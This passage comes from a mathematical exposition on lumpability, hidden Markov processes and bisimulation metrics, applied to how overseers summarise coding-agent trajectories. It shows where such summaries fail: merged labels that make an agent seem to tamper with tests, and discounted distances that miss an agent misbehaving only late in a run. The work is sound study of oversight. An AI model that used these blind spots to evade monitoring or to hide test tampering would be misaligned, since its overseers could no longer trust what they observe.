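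We now merge B and C under the label "read" and follow 1,000 occasions on which the agent starts to read, 500 in B and 500 in C. After the first page, 450 of the B cases and 50 of the C cases return to writing, so the chance of leaving is 0.50. That leaves 50 cases in B and 450 in C. After the second page, 45 cases from each state return, so the chance falls to 90/500, or 0.18. Of the remaining 5 cases in B and 405 in C, about 45 return after the third page, so the chance falls to 0.11.

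| Pages read so far | Share of cases in C | Chance of writing next |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.90 | 0.18 |
| 3 | 0.988 | 0.110 |
| 4 | 0.999 | 0.101 |
| Many | close to 1 | close to 0.10 |

Neither B nor C becomes harder to leave as the agent reads. But the cases in B mostly end early, so the ones that last are nearly all in C. To someone who sees only the labels, the agent therefore seems less likely to stop the longer it reads.

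The fitted chain hides this pattern. A visit to B lasts 1/0.9 steps on average and a visit to C lasts 1/0.1, so C supplies nine-tenths of all the steps with the label "read". The weighted average is 0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.18, and the fitted chain reports this as the chance of leaving at every step. (It equals the chance after two pages because the mixture of B and C happens to be the same there.)

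Kemeny and Snell note that if an unlumpable chain has settled into its long-run behavior, the fitted probabilities are still correct for a single step, and so are the long-run shares of time under each label. The fitted two-step probabilities, however, are generally wrong. The reading agent shows how far apart the two can be:

| | Agent | Fitted chain |
|---|---|---|
| Long-run share of steps spent writing | 0.15 | 0.15 |
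| Mean length of a spell of reading | 5.6 steps | 5.6 steps |
| Spells that last one step | 50% | 18% |
| Spells that last more than 20 steps | 6.1% | 1.9% |
| Chance of writing two steps after a random "read" step | 0.09 | 0.15 |
| Mean wait for writing from a random "read" step | 9.1 steps | 5.6 steps |

If an overseer used the fitted chain to set an alarm for unusually long spells of reading, an agent behaving normally would trigger it three times as often as expected.

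For the grouping to be strongly lumpable, B and C must have the same probability of returning to A. If both return with probability 0.18, the fitted chain is the same as before, but it is correct after any number of pages. The rest of the probability can be divided between B and C in any way. Changing how often A leads to B rather than C would not help unless the agent stopped visiting one of them.

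### Groupings that work only from some starting points

A chain is *weakly lumpable* for a grouping if at least one starting distribution makes the labels a Markov chain. This can happen without strong lumpability. Suppose B and C keep their different chances of returning to A, 0.9 and 0.1, but whenever the agent goes on reading, it picks the short or the long file afresh with equal probability. If a run starts with writing, the agent is equally likely to be in B or C after every page, so its chance of returning to A is always 0.5 and the labels form a Markov chain. But if a run starts in C, that chance is 0.1 after the first page and 0.5 after each later one.

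This can matter when people reuse a diagram built from runs that all started the same way, for example with a fresh copy of a project. If an overseer then restarts the agent from a state saved mid-run, the labels may no longer follow the chain that fitted the original runs so well.

*Weak lumping of left-invariant random walks on left cosets of finite groups* (Crane, Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2024) illustrates the idea with a card counter who sees only the top card of a deck. The full state is the order of the deck, and the label is the top card. In one of the paper's shuffles, the dealer moves the top card to a random position. Suppose the deck has four cards, in the order queen, jack, ace, king. The next top card is the queen with probability 1/4 and the jack with probability 3/4. If the jack and ace were swapped, the ace would have the 3/4 chance instead, so the grouping is not strongly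 lumpable. But if the deck starts in a random order, each of the four cards comes next with probability 1/4 whatever the counter has seen, so memorizing earlier top cards doesn't help.

Kemeny and Snell describe two conditions under which past labels don't help predict the next one. In the first, which is the condition for strong lumpability, even knowing the exact full state would not improve the prediction. In the second, which Crane and colleagues call *exact lumping*, the past labels always leave the observer with the same probabilities for the full states under the present label, as they do for the card counter and for the agent that picks files afresh. Either condition is enough for weak lumpability, but neither is necessary. Kemeny and Snell construct a four-state chain that is weakly lumpable and meets neither.

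They also prove that if any starting distribution makes the summary Markov, the chain's long-run distribution does too, and that all such distributions give the same transition probabilities. For a reversible chain, one whose long-run statistics are the same when the record runs backward, weak lumpability implies strong lumpability. The original reading agent is reversible because B and C connect only to A and to themselves, so no starting distribution can make its labels Markov.

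Because of weak lumpability, a good fit is limited evidence about an agent. The card counter faces 2 bits of uncertainty at each shuffle, while someone who knows the order of the deck faces only 0.81 bits, so more than half of the counter's uncertainty is aggregation randomness. For the agent that picks files afresh, aggregation accounts for 0.53 bits of the 1 bit of uncertainty at "read". In both cases the labels are perfectly Markov, so no test of the Markov property could detect that the summary omits information.

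### How far back an observer may have to look

Any function of a Markov chain is called a *hidden Markov process* because an observer sees the outputs but not the states behind them. Burke and Rosenblatt studied such functions in a 1958 paper, and Kemeny and Snell based part of their account of weak lumpability on it.

For the original reading agent, the labels do not form a Markov chain of any finite order, so using the last two or three labels instead of one does not fully repair the summary. The chance of leaving after $n$ pages differs from the chance after $n+1$ pages for every $n$, so an observer who remembers only the last $k$ labels, all of them "read", still lacks useful information. But after four pages the chance is already 0.101 and can never fall below 0.1, so a chain of order four would predict this agent almost perfectly.

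David Blackwell's 1957 work, which Geiger and Temmel restate, explains where the infinity comes from. An observer who has seen all the labels so far can assign a probability to each full state, and these probabilities contain all the information the labels give about the future. They change with each new label and form a Markov process themselves. For the reading agent, the probability of being in C rises from 0.5 to 0.9, 0.988, 0.999 and so on, without repeating until the agent writes again. The observer can therefore have infinitely many states of knowledge about a process with only three states and two labels.

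Jurgens and Crutchfield (2020), in *Shannon Entropy Rate of Hidden Markov Processes*, report that this is usual even when the underlying chain is finite. It also makes the randomness of a label sequence hard to calculate. The *entropy rate* measures this randomness as the long-run uncertainty about the next label for an observer who knows all the previous ones. Blackwell wrote it as an integral over the observer's possible states of knowledge, which *An efficient algorithm for the entropy rate of a hidden Markov model* (2014) describes as difficult to evaluate. Jurgens and Crutchfield state that no finite formula exists but give an efficient numerical method.

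The reading agent is an easy case, because the label "write" reveals the full state and so resets the observer's knowledge. Its entropy rates can be compared with those of the fitted chain:

| | Bits per step |
|---|---|
| Next label, from the present label only (the fitted chain) | 0.58 |
| Next full state, from the present full state | 0.55 |
| Next label, from all past labels | 0.50 |
| Next label, from the present full state | 0.40 |

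The fitted chain, with two labels, has 0.58 bits of randomness per step, while the agent, with all three states, has 0.40. The difference of 0.18 bits is the chain's aggregation randomness. An observer could remove 0.08 bits of it by remembering more labels, but the other 0.10 bits would remain however many labels the observer remembered. *Software in the natural world* (2024) uses the same comparison to separate the two kinds of lumpability. In the long run, weak lumpability means that past labels don't help predict the next label once the present one is known, and strong lumpability means that the full state doesn't help either.

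### Finite order and lost information

Geiger and Temmel extend strong lumpability to longer histories. A grouping is *strongly k-lumpable* if, from every starting distribution, the last $k$ labels are enough to predict the next one, with the same probabilities each time. They prove that this holds exactly when

$$H(Y_k \mid Y_0, Y_1, \dots, Y_{k-1}) = H(Y_k \mid X_0, Y_1, \dots, Y_{k-1}).$$

In words, an observer who knows the last $k$ labels gains nothing by also learning the full state behind the oldest one. For $k = 1$, this is again the condition that aggregation randomness is zero.

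One of their examples has order two. States 1 and 2 share the label "a", states 3 and 4 share the label "b", and the transition probabilities are as follows:

| From | To state 1 | To state 2 | To state 3 | To state 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| State 1 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0 | 0 |
| State 2 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| State 3 or state 4 | 0.2 | 0.05 | 0.375 | 0.375 |

The process can move from "a" to "b" only from state 2, where it does so with probability 0.5. When it has just arrived from "b", it is in state 2 with probability 0.2, so it leaves "a" with probability 0.1. If it stays, the probability that it is in state 2 rises to 0.4 and remains there, so it leaves with probability 0.2 at each later step. An observer therefore needs to know only whether the label before the present "a" was "a" or "b". The order is finite because states 1 and 2 divide their moves within "a" in the same ratio, 3 to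 2, so after one step inside the group, the process's probable state no longer depends on where it was before. Changing state 1's probabilities from 0.6 and 0.4 to 0.61 and 0.39 would make the order infinite.

Labels can have a finite order and still lose information about the full chain. In this example, the entropy rate falls from 1.48 bits per step for the full states to 0.73 for the labels. Geiger and Temmel show that a grouping lowers the entropy rate if and only if two different paths through the full states can start in the same state, end in the same state, and have the same labels throughout. The reading agent has such a pair, A–B–A and A–C–A. Once it is writing again, nothing that happens later can reveal which file it read. Each repetition loses more information, so the total loss grows in proportion to the length of the run.

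If no such pair exists, an observer who knows the labels and the first and last full states can reconstruct every step in between, so the total loss stays below a fixed limit however long the run. There is no intermediate case for the finite chains that Geiger and Temmel consider, in which every state can eventually reach every other and there is no fixed cycle length. Their criterion depends only on which transitions are possible, not on how probable they are. *Graph-Based Lossless Markov Lumpings* (2015) therefore notes that if every state can move to every other in one step, the only lossless summaries rename the states without merging any.

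A grouping can also preserve the entropy rate without having a finite order. Suppose that writing now comes in two forms, labeled "fix" and "feature". The agent always reads the short file after "fix" and the long one after "feature". When it finishes reading, it picks one of the two forms of writing at random. The labels lose no information, because the latest writing label shows which file the agent is reading. But after 30 steps of "read", an observer has to look back 31 labels to find it. A one-step diagram would again show a single probability of leaving "read", even though the full record is enough to tell which file the agent is reading.

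### Leaving out steps instead of merging states

Analysts also shorten records in time by keeping only every tenth step or by replacing a run of identical entries with one. Both operations preserve the Markov property if the record contains full states. Geiger and Temmel show that if an observer knows the full state at several past times, only the latest matters for predicting the future. Every $k$-th full state therefore forms a Markov chain, with transition matrix $P^k$ if the original chain's matrix is $P$. Kemeny and Snell get the transition matrix for the chain without repeats by setting each state's probability of staying put to zero and rescaling its other probabilities to add up to 1. They also show that a chain remains Markov if an observer records it only while it is in a chosen set of states.

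The same operations do not always preserve the Markov property when applied to labels. If an observer keeps every third label of the original reading agent, the chance that "write" follows "read" is 0.22 at the first recorded "read", then 0.16, then 0.15. Keeping every second label does produce a Markov chain, but only because two probabilities happen to be equal. To be writing two steps later, the agent must stay once and then return, which has probability 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09 in B and 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09 in C. If C's chance of returning were 0.2, these probabilities would be 0.09 and 0.16, and the recorded labels would no longer form a Markov chain.

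Dropping repeated labels turns the reading agent's record into a strict alternation of "write" and "read". This is a Markov chain, but it omits how long the agent reads. For the fixed-schedule agent, which edits and tests twice before it submits, dropping repeats changes nothing because no label follows itself. An observer still needs the last three labels to predict what comes after a test.

The order of merging states and dropping repeats can also matter. Suppose that from either B or C, the agent returns to A with probability 0.18 and is otherwise in B at the next step. Grouping B and C as "read" is then strongly lumpable. But if an analyst drops repeated full states before merging, B always leads to A, while C still leads to A with probability 0.18. The chance of leaving "read" is now 0.59 at the first step and 1 after that, so the labels are no longer Markov. Tian and Kannan (2006),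 in *Lumpability and Commutativity of Markov Processes*, prove that for lumpable processes in continuous time, the two orders give the same result only if the process never moves directly between two states in the same group.

A language-model agent's full state includes its context, which changes at nearly every step, so full states almost never repeat. When software shortens "edit, edit, edit" to a single "edit", it drops repeated labels from steps whose full states differed. The results about full states therefore don't guarantee that the shortened record is Markov.

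## What changes when the summary covers an agent that chooses actions?

In the examples so far, the agent and its environment together formed one Markov chain. A Markov decision process separates them. The environment determines where each action leads, and the policy determines how often the agent takes it, so two full states can have the same outcomes for every action even though the agent chooses differently in them. Engineers also merge states so that a program can choose good actions with less computation, and a summary that is good enough for this can still describe the agent's behavior incorrectly.

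### Bisimulation

*Bisimulation* comes from the theory of concurrent programs, where two processes are bisimilar if each can match every move of the other indefinitely. Givan, Dean and Greig adapted it to Markov decision processes in 2003, and Ferns, Panangaden and Precup (2004), in *Metrics for Finite Markov Decision Processes*, restate their definition. Let $r(x,a)$ be the expected reward for action $a$ in full state $x$, and let $p(z' \mid x,a)$ be the probability that the next full state has the label $z'$. A grouping is a bisimulation if any two states $x_1$ and $x_2$ with the same label satisfy

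$$r(x_1,a) = r(x_2,a) \quad \text{and} \quad p(z' \mid x_1,a) = p(z' \mid x_2,a)$$

for every action and every label. To find the coarsest such grouping, an algorithm puts all the states in one group, splits any group whose members differ in rewards or in their probabilities of reaching some group, and repeats until nothing splits. An earlier algorithm by Dean and Givan (1997), in *Model Minimization in Markov Decision Processes*, can start from any grouping, so it would also work for an analyst who wants to keep "edit" and "test" apart from the outset.

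If the agent has a fixed policy $\pi$, we can average over its actions:

$$r^\pi(x) = \sum_a \pi(a \mid x)\, r(x,a), \qquad p^\pi(z' \mid x) = \sum_a \pi(a \mid x)\, p(z' \mid x,a)$$

*Scalable methods for computing state similarity in deterministic Markov Decision Processes* (Castro, 2019) defines *on-policy bisimulation*, which requires merged states to have equal values of these two averages. The condition on $p^\pi$ is the condition for strong lumpability, so on-policy bisimulation is strong lumpability with matching rewards.

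Ordinary bisimulation does not guarantee this. Castro describes a grid with an exact copy of itself stacked on top, where every move has a 50% chance of taking the agent to the other layer. The two copies of each cell are bisimilar because the layer does not affect rewards or which cells the agent can reach. But suppose an agent always turns left on the lower layer and right on the upper one. An observer who merges the layers will see it turn left or right at random, with 1 bit of aggregation randomness at each turn. Merging the layers is safe for describing the agent only if the agent also ignores the layer, and we cannot determine that from the environment alone.

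### Five kinds of summary for acting

An agent may not need everything that bisimulation preserves to act well. In 2006, Li, Walsh and Littman sorted earlier methods of merging states into five types, based on what merged states must have in common. Their paper *Transferring State Abstractions Between MDPs* summarizes the scheme. The *value* of an action is the expected total reward, with later rewards discounted, if the agent takes that action now and then follows some policy.

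| Type | What merged states share | What the summary may lose |
|---|---|---|
| Model-irrelevance (bisimulation) | Rewards and probabilities of each next label, for every action | Which full state the agent is in |
| $Q^\pi$-irrelevance | The value of every action, under every policy that goes by the labels | Where actions lead |
| $Q^*$-irrelevance | The value of every action if the agent acts optimally afterwards | Also the values under worse policies |
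| $a^*$-irrelevance | The best action and its value | Also how bad the other actions are |
| $\pi^*$-irrelevance (policy-irrelevance) | The best action | Also how much that action is worth |

Each condition is weaker than the one above it, so it lets a summary merge more states. Walsh and colleagues describe a grid whose full state has a horizontal position, a vertical position, a color and a counter. To preserve the value of every action, a summary needs both coordinates and the color, because the penalty for changing the color depends on the current color. The best action and its value depend only on the two coordinates, and the best action by itself depends only on the horizontal position.

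That last summary is the smallest, but a program that plans with it gets a policy that is suboptimal in the real grid. Planning with any of the other four types always gives an optimal policy. Q-learning, a method that estimates the values of actions from experience, converges to the correct values with the first three types. With $a^*$-irrelevance, its estimates may never settle if the agent's behavior changes while it learns, although the best action can still be identified from them. With policy-irrelevance, Q-learning can settle on a worse action.

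Only the first type restricts where merged states may lead. A diagram of an agent mostly shows where states lead, so the guarantees of the other four types are of very little use to its reader.

### The same best action with different results

Suppose a coding agent's test has failed. In state C the fault is in the code, and in state T it is in the test itself. The agent can diagnose the failure, which earns nothing at that step, or give up, which ends the run with 0.2 points. Diagnosis leads from C to an edit of the code and from T to an edit of the test, and either edit ends the run with 1 point. With a discount factor of 0.9, diagnosing is worth 0.9 × 1 = 0.9 in both states. Now merge C and T under the label "failure", and suppose that they occur equally often:

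| | C | T | "Failure" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value of diagnosing | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Value of giving up | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Chance that diagnosis leads to a code edit | 1 | 0 | 1/2 |
| Chance that diagnosis leads to a test edit | 0 | 1 | 1/2 |

The merged label gives the right values and therefore the right choice of action. As a description of the agent's behavior, though, it is badly wrong. The agent changes a test only when the test is faulty, but under the merged label it appears to edit tests at random after half of its failures. That would alarm an overseer who worries about agents tampering with tests to make them pass.

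Bisimulation would prevent the mistake only if code edits and test edits stay separate. Both edits earn 1 point and end the run, so the coarsest bisimulation merges them, and then C and T can share a label too. Rewards reflect what the task's designer wanted, but an overseer may care about differences that don't affect the reward. This can be fixed by treating the overseer's labels as outputs and merging states only if they share a label. If Dean and Givan's algorithm started from a grouping that separates code edits from test edits, it would split "failure" into C and T.

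### Acting well without the Markov property

Hutter (2014), in *Extreme State Aggregation Beyond MDPs*, proves that labels can support near-optimal action even if they are nowhere near Markov. The environment's response in his setting may depend on the entire history of observations, actions and rewards, and the summary map assigns a label to each history. A planner averages over the histories under each label to get an ordinary Markov decision process, and then solves it as if the labels were Markov. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, and the optimal value of each action differs by at most $\varepsilon$ between histories with the same label, the resulting policy loses at most

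$$\frac{2\varepsilon}{(1-\gamma)^2}$$

compared with the best policy that uses the full history. Here $\gamma$ is the discount factor.

The result holds for any weights in the average, because a weighted average of numbers that are all within $\varepsilon$ of one another is within $\varepsilon$ of each. Averaging therefore adds an error of at most $\varepsilon$ per step, and with discounting the errors sum to at most $\varepsilon/(1-\gamma)$. An agent that chooses between actions using values off by that much can lose up to twice that amount at each decision, and summing over decisions multiplies the bound by another $1/(1-\gamma)$. With $\gamma = 0.9$ and $\varepsilon = 0.001$, the loss is at most 0.2 out of a possible 10. With $\gamma = 0.99$ and the same $\varepsilon$, it could be as much as 20 out of 100, so the guarantee is much weaker for agents that plan far ahead.

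Hutter gives an example with four states and two labels. Two states share the first label, but one is followed by that label half of the time and the other never is. They still have the same value, about 4.74 if $\gamma = 0.9$, because the one that takes longer to reach the better label earns a reward of 0.24 in the meantime. A planner can therefore merge them safely, but the transition probabilities fitted to the merged state would be wrong for both.

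He also shows that sharing a best action is not enough without similar values. Take two states and an agent that cares only about the next reward:

| | Reward in state 0 | Reward in state 1 | Where the action leads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action α | 1/6 | 1 | Always state 0 |
| Action β | 0 | 1/2 | Either state, with probability 1/2 |

Action α is better in both states. But an agent that always takes α spends its time in state 0 and earns 1/6 per step, while one that always takes β earns 1/4. Anyone who merged the states and compared the averages would choose β. An overseer could make the same error by comparing how often two actions succeed after a label such as "failure", if one action tends to put the agent in harder situations.

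How many labels does near-optimal action need? Hutter's method groups histories by the values of their actions, and his bound on the number of groups applies to every environment, however complicated. With four actions, $\gamma = 0.9$ and a tolerated loss of 10% of the maximum value, it comes to about 16 trillion. Majeed and Hutter (2021), in *Reducing Planning Complexity of General Reinforcement Learning with Non-Markovian Abstractions*, use a different non-Markov grouping whose bound is of the order of

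$$\frac{A \, 2^A}{\varepsilon (1-\gamma)^2}$$

for $A$ actions. For the same case that is 64,000, times a constant.

A summary must meet a stricter standard when it covers an agent that chooses actions. In *Markov Abstractions for PAC Reinforcement Learning in Non-Markov Decision Processes*, Ronca, Licks and De Giacomo (2022) let two histories share a label only if, after either history, every action has the same probabilities of leading to each next observation and reward. They note that Hutter's groupings don't have to preserve these dynamics. A label that meets their condition is enough to predict how the environment will respond to an action, but predicting what the agent will do also requires its policy.

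### Why the probabilities depend on the policy and the step

When merged states lead to different places, there may be no correct set of probabilities for the labels. In the example from Vereecken and colleagues, an action's effect and reward both depend on the action before it. The same action earns 0 after one earlier action and 1 after the other. Any weights on the two merged states that add up to 1 produce a valid Markov decision process. With equal weights, the action earns 1/2 on average, a reward the agent never receives.

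One might take the weights from the records, as a fitted chain does. Allen and colleagues point out that these weights can change with the policy and even from step to step. If $P_t^\pi(x)$ is the probability that an agent with policy $\pi$ is in the full state $x$ at step $t$, the correct weight for $x$ under its label $z$ is

$$B_t^\pi(x \mid z) = \frac{P_t^\pi(x)}{\sum_{\tilde x:\, g(\tilde x)=z} P_t^\pi(\tilde x)}.$$

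Suppose the agent with the failing tests keeps working after each edit. Early failures would mostly come from the code, and later ones from the tests, because by then the agent has repaired most of the code. The chance that diagnosis leads to a test edit therefore rises during the run, even though the agent responds to each kind of fault the same way throughout. A more skillful agent makes fewer mistakes in its code, so a larger share of its failures would come from faulty tests. Its diagram would show more test edits per failure, and someone comparing the two agents might wrongly conclude that the more skillful one is more inclined to tamper with tests.

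Allen and colleagues call a summary Markov if an observer who knows the present label learns nothing more about the full state from earlier labels and actions. This condition is close to the exact lumping in the previous section. It requires more than a Markov sequence of labels. If every state has the same label, the sequence is trivially Markov, but earlier actions can still reveal which state the agent is in.

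They prove that two conditions together are sufficient. The *inverse-model condition* concerns guessing the action from a transition. An observer who knows the full states before and after must assign each action the same probability as one who knows only the two labels. The *density-ratio condition* is

$$\frac{P(z' \mid z)}{P(z')} = \frac{P(x' \mid z)}{P(x')}$$

for every full state $x'$ with the label $z'$. In words, learning the previous label changes the probability of each full state under $z'$ by the same factor as it changes the probability of $z'$ itself.

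These conditions work because, once the present label is known, they make history useless for identifying the full state behind it. Rearranging the density-ratio condition yields $P(x' \mid z', z) = P(x' \mid z')$, so the previous label gives no clue about that state. The inverse-model condition implies that the action gives no further clue, because a given action is equally likely whichever full state lies behind $z'$. The same argument applies to each earlier step, back to the start of the run.

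The inverse-model condition is not sufficient on its own. In Allen and colleagues' four-state process, an observer can identify the action from each transition between labels, so the condition holds. But the observer can still use earlier labels to tell which of the merged states the agent is in. If the agent repeats one action $N$ times there, the observer has to remember what happened $N+1$ steps ago.

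To train a summary map, they use one neural network to guess the action from two successive labels and another to tell real successive pairs from shuffled ones. The labels are points in a continuous space rather than words from a list. They tested the method by training a map on noisy images of a 6 × 6 grid, without rewards. A program that then learned to navigate from the map's labels did as well as one given the true position. Training with only the first network worked about equally well on this grid, so the evidence that the second condition matters comes from the counterexample, not this experiment.

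Their theorem covers policies that act the same way in all the full states under a label. That assumption is reasonable for an agent that receives only the labels. But an overseer usually assigns labels after the agent has acted, and the agent has never used them. The theorem doesn't cover a coding agent that responds differently to C and T, or the agent that turns left on one layer of the grid and right on the other.

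### Distances instead of exact equality

Bisimulation requires exact equality, which estimated probabilities almost never satisfy. Ferns and colleagues replace it with a distance that is zero for bisimilar states and grows smoothly as their rewards and transitions diverge. With rewards between 0 and 1, one version is

$$d(x_1,x_2) = \max_a \Big[ (1-\gamma)\,|r(x_1,a)-r(x_2,a)| + \gamma\, W_d\big(p(\cdot \mid x_1,a),\, p(\cdot \mid x_2,a)\big) \Big].$$

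$W_d$ is the Kantorovich, or Wasserstein, distance between two probability distributions. If we picture each distribution as piles of sand on the states, $W_d$ is the least total work needed to turn one set of piles into the other, where the work of moving sand between two states is the amount moved times the distance $d$ between them. Since $d$ appears on both sides of the formula, the calculation starts with all distances at zero and applies the formula repeatedly until the distances stop changing.

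The distance limits how much the optimal values $V^*$ of two states can differ:

$$|V^*(x_1) - V^*(x_2)| \le \frac{d(x_1,x_2)}{1-\gamma}$$

If an analyst merges states that all lie within $\varepsilon$ of a chosen central state, the merged state's value is within $2\varepsilon/(1-\gamma)^2$ of each member's true value. With $\gamma = 0.9$ and $\varepsilon = 0.01$, the error can be at most 2, where the largest possible value is 10.

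These guarantees come from a worst-case comparison, in which the formula uses the action for which the two states differ most. Castro gives an example where the resulting bound is useless. In each of two states, the best policy earns a reward of $K$ at every step, but the action that earns it is called "a" in one state and "b" in the other. With $\gamma = 0.9$, both states are worth $10K$, yet the distance between them is $K$, so the bound allows their values to differ by as much as $10K$. The bound is this loose because the formula compares "a" with "a" and "b" with "b", including actions that no sensible agent would take.

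### The distance for one given agent

Castro's on-policy distance uses the averages over the agent's own actions:

$$d^\pi(x_1,x_2) = |r^\pi(x_1)-r^\pi(x_2)| + \gamma\, W_{d^\pi}\big(p^\pi(\cdot \mid x_1),\, p^\pi(\cdot \mid x_2)\big)$$

He proves that the values of two states under the policy differ by at most this distance. This is the natural version for someone who watches one particular agent, because actions the agent never takes don't affect the distance and actions don't have to match by name.

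An observer can also let the reward stand for the label. For the reading agent of the previous section, give 1 point for each step of writing and 0 for each step of reading. State B is reading a short file and C a long one. With $\gamma = 0.9$, the distances are as follows:

| Chance of returning to writing from B and from C | Distance between B and C | Difference in value |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 and 0.1 | 1.38 | 1.08 |
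| 0.18 and 0.19 | 0.04 | 0.03 |
| 0.18 and 0.18 | 0 | 0 |

Neither of the first two rows meets the condition in the lumpability theorem. Measured by the distance, however, merging B and C does real harm in the first row and hardly any in the second.

*Distances for Markov chains from sample streams* (Calo, Jonsson and colleagues, 2025) gives an equivalent definition that makes these numbers easier to interpret. It pairs the chance events of a run that starts in B with those of a run that starts in C, so that the two runs stay as similar as possible. The distance is the expected number of steps at which one run is writing and the other is reading, with later steps discounted. Under the pairing, neither run's present may depend on the other's future.

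Because of this rule, the distance can separate agents that no record of labels could distinguish. Suppose two agents write a plan and then edit either the code or a test, each with probability 1/2. One tosses a coin to choose before it writes the plan and the other tosses afterwards, and the label "plan" hides the result. If editing a test earns 1 point and nothing else does, their starting states are about 0.41 apart, although their label sequences have identical probabilities. *Equivalence Relations in Fully and Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (Castro, Panangaden and Precup, 2009) compares bisimulation with the weaker *trace equivalence*, which requires only that two states give the same probabilities for sequences of observations, and shows that the relationship between the two depends on how much of the state is observable.

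Allen and colleagues object that the on-policy distance can be too weak, because it has to be updated whenever the policy changes. An overseer who gives the agent a new model or new instructions would need to compute it again. It also can't be used to predict what would happen if the overseer blocked an action and forced the agent to do something else, since two states can be identical under the agent's current policy but very different under others. Ordinary bisimulation covers those cases.

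### Recent progress in computing the distances

The basic calculation repeatedly solves a transport problem for every action and pair of states, and its running time grows slightly faster than the fourth power of the number of states. Finding the best summary using exact or approximate equivalence can be harder still. Even-Dar and Mansour (2003) show in *Approximate Equivalence of Markov Decision Processes* that finding the smallest process equivalent to a given one within a tolerance is NP-hard, so probably no method is fast in every case.

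Checking a given pair of states is easier. *On the Complexity of Robust Markov Decision Processes and Bisimulation Metrics* (2026) turns computing the distance between states of a decision process into a planning problem in which an opponent picks the transition probabilities from a permitted set. Standard planning methods can solve this problem, and in the paper's experiments they were more efficient than applying the original formula repeatedly. Polynomial-time algorithms already existed for Markov chains, the case that applies when observing a fixed agent.

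Until recently, methods with guarantees also needed the exact transition probabilities. Calo and colleagues introduced the first that needs only sample runs. For chains with $m$ and $n$ states, it reaches an accuracy of $\varepsilon$ after roughly

$$\frac{mn(m+n)}{\varepsilon^2}$$

transitions from each chain, ignoring constants and logarithms. For two chains of 25 states, the size of the SWE-agent diagram, an accuracy of 0.1 would take about 3 million transitions from each. The SWE-agent records contain about 174,000 steps. That is a worst-case guarantee, and fewer may be enough in practice.

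*Differentiating Bisimulation Metrics* (2026) uses the distance to fit chains with adjustable parameters, and notes that the distance between two chains can be used to compare the behavior of two policies. But this comparison is valid only if the chains are Markov. The fixed-schedule and coin-flipping agents have the same fitted chain, so the distance between their chains is zero even though the agents differ.

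Discounting gives little weight to differences that appear late in a long run. With $\gamma = 0.9$, a difference that first appears after 87 steps, the average length of a SWE-agent run, counts for about one ten-thousandth as much as a difference at the start. An overseer who relies on a discounted distance could easily miss an agent that behaves normally until the end of its task. *Game-Theoretic Foundations for Undiscounted Bisimulation Metrics* (2026) develops undiscounted distances based on games in which one player's gain is the other's loss. So far the theory covers only finite sets of states and actions.

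## When does a summary suggest memory or hidden modes that the agent does not have?

If an agent's next label depends on several earlier ones, the agent does not necessarily have memory, or a mood or strategy that lasts for a while, though observers often infer that it does. Merging states can create this dependence, as it did for the agent that seemed to get stuck in its reading. Pooling runs from agents that differ can too, even if no single run contains any dependence. An analyst who fits a model with hidden modes may also find too many of them because another assumption in the model is wrong.

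### Pooling agents that differ

Suppose a collection of records covers many coding agents. When a command fails, an agent either retries it or tries something else. Half of the agents retry with probability 0.9 and the other half with probability 0.1. Each agent makes each choice independently of its earlier ones, so no agent has memory.

Take 100 agents of each kind. After the first failure, 90 of the persistent agents and 10 of the others retry. Of these 100 agents, 81 + 1 = 82 retry again after the second failure. Of the 100 agents that tried something else the first time, 9 + 9 = 18 retry after the second failure. In the pooled records, the chance of a retry is therefore 0.82 after a retry and 0.18 otherwise. If $p$ is an agent's own probability of retrying, the pooled chance of a retry after a retry is

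$$\frac{E[p^2]}{E[p]} = E[p] + \frac{\mathrm{Var}(p)}{E[p]},$$

which here is 0.5 + 0.16/0.5. Any variation between the agents makes retries appear to encourage more retries.

An agent with a real habit could produce the same fitted chain. Suppose that every agent repeats its previous choice with probability 0.82 and starts with either choice equally often:

| | Two kinds of memoryless agent, pooled | One kind of agent with a habit |
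|---|---|---|
| Chance of a retry after a retry | 0.82 | 0.82 |
| Chance of a retry after trying something else | 0.18 | 0.18 |
| Chance of a retry after a retry and then something else | 0.50 | 0.18 |
| Chance of a retry after three retries in a row | 0.90 | 0.82 |
| Runs with exactly five retries in ten failures | 0.15% | 11% |

For the agent with a habit, the next choice depends only on the latest one. In the pooled records, earlier choices help predict the next one only because they are evidence of which kind of agent is running. One retry and one other choice are equally likely from both kinds, so the chance of a retry returns to 0.5.

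The two kinds of agent could also be the same software on two types of task. Fitting a model with hidden modes to the pooled runs would then produce two modes, one for each type of task. But an analyst would be wrong to describe them as states that the agent moves between, because no run switches from one mode to the other.

### Movers and stayers

Sociologists ran into this problem in the 1950s, when Blumen, Kogan and McCarthy used Markov chains to describe how workers move between industries. In a Markov chain, the chance of staying in a state for two periods in a row is the square of the chance of staying for one. More workers stayed than this rule predicts. Their 1955 *mover-stayer model*, in which some people follow a Markov chain and the rest never move, fitted the records better.

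McFarland (1970), in *Intragenerational Social Mobility as a Markov Process*, went further and gave each person a separate matrix of transition probabilities. Over $k$ periods, the population then follows the average of the $k$-th powers of these matrices, while a fitted chain uses the $k$-th power of their average. For the retrying agents, the average chance of two retries in a row is (0.81 + 0.01)/2 = 0.41, but the square of the average chance of one retry is 0.25.

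Other sociologists at the time explained the same records by "cumulative inertia", the idea that staying longer in a position makes a person less likely to leave it. McFarland pointed out that his own model reverses cause and effect, with people staying longer because they were always unlikely to leave.

McFarland also mentioned merged states as a rival explanation. Critics of the Markov chain had shown only that it failed for their own categories of occupation, and it might have worked for others. He thought this nearly impossible to test, because there are so many ways to sort occupations and fine categories leave too few people in each. He did not fit his model to any mobility records, so his paper shows that differences between people could explain the pattern but not that they do.

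### True and spurious state dependence

Heckman (1981), in *Heterogeneity and State Dependence*, named the two possibilities. *True state dependence* means that an event changes later behavior, so an otherwise identical person who had not experienced it would behave differently. *Spurious state dependence* means that the event only reveals a lasting, unmeasured difference between people.

This distinction affects whether an intervention has a lasting effect. In Heckman's unemployment example, if being out of work makes people less employable, a short-term program that creates jobs also lowers unemployment in the long run, but if some people were always more likely to lose their jobs, the program has no lasting effect. Similarly, if an overseer blocked a retry and made the agent try something else, the agent with a habit would be less likely to retry at the next failure, with the chance falling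 from 0.82 to 0.18, but the chance for the memoryless agents would not change.

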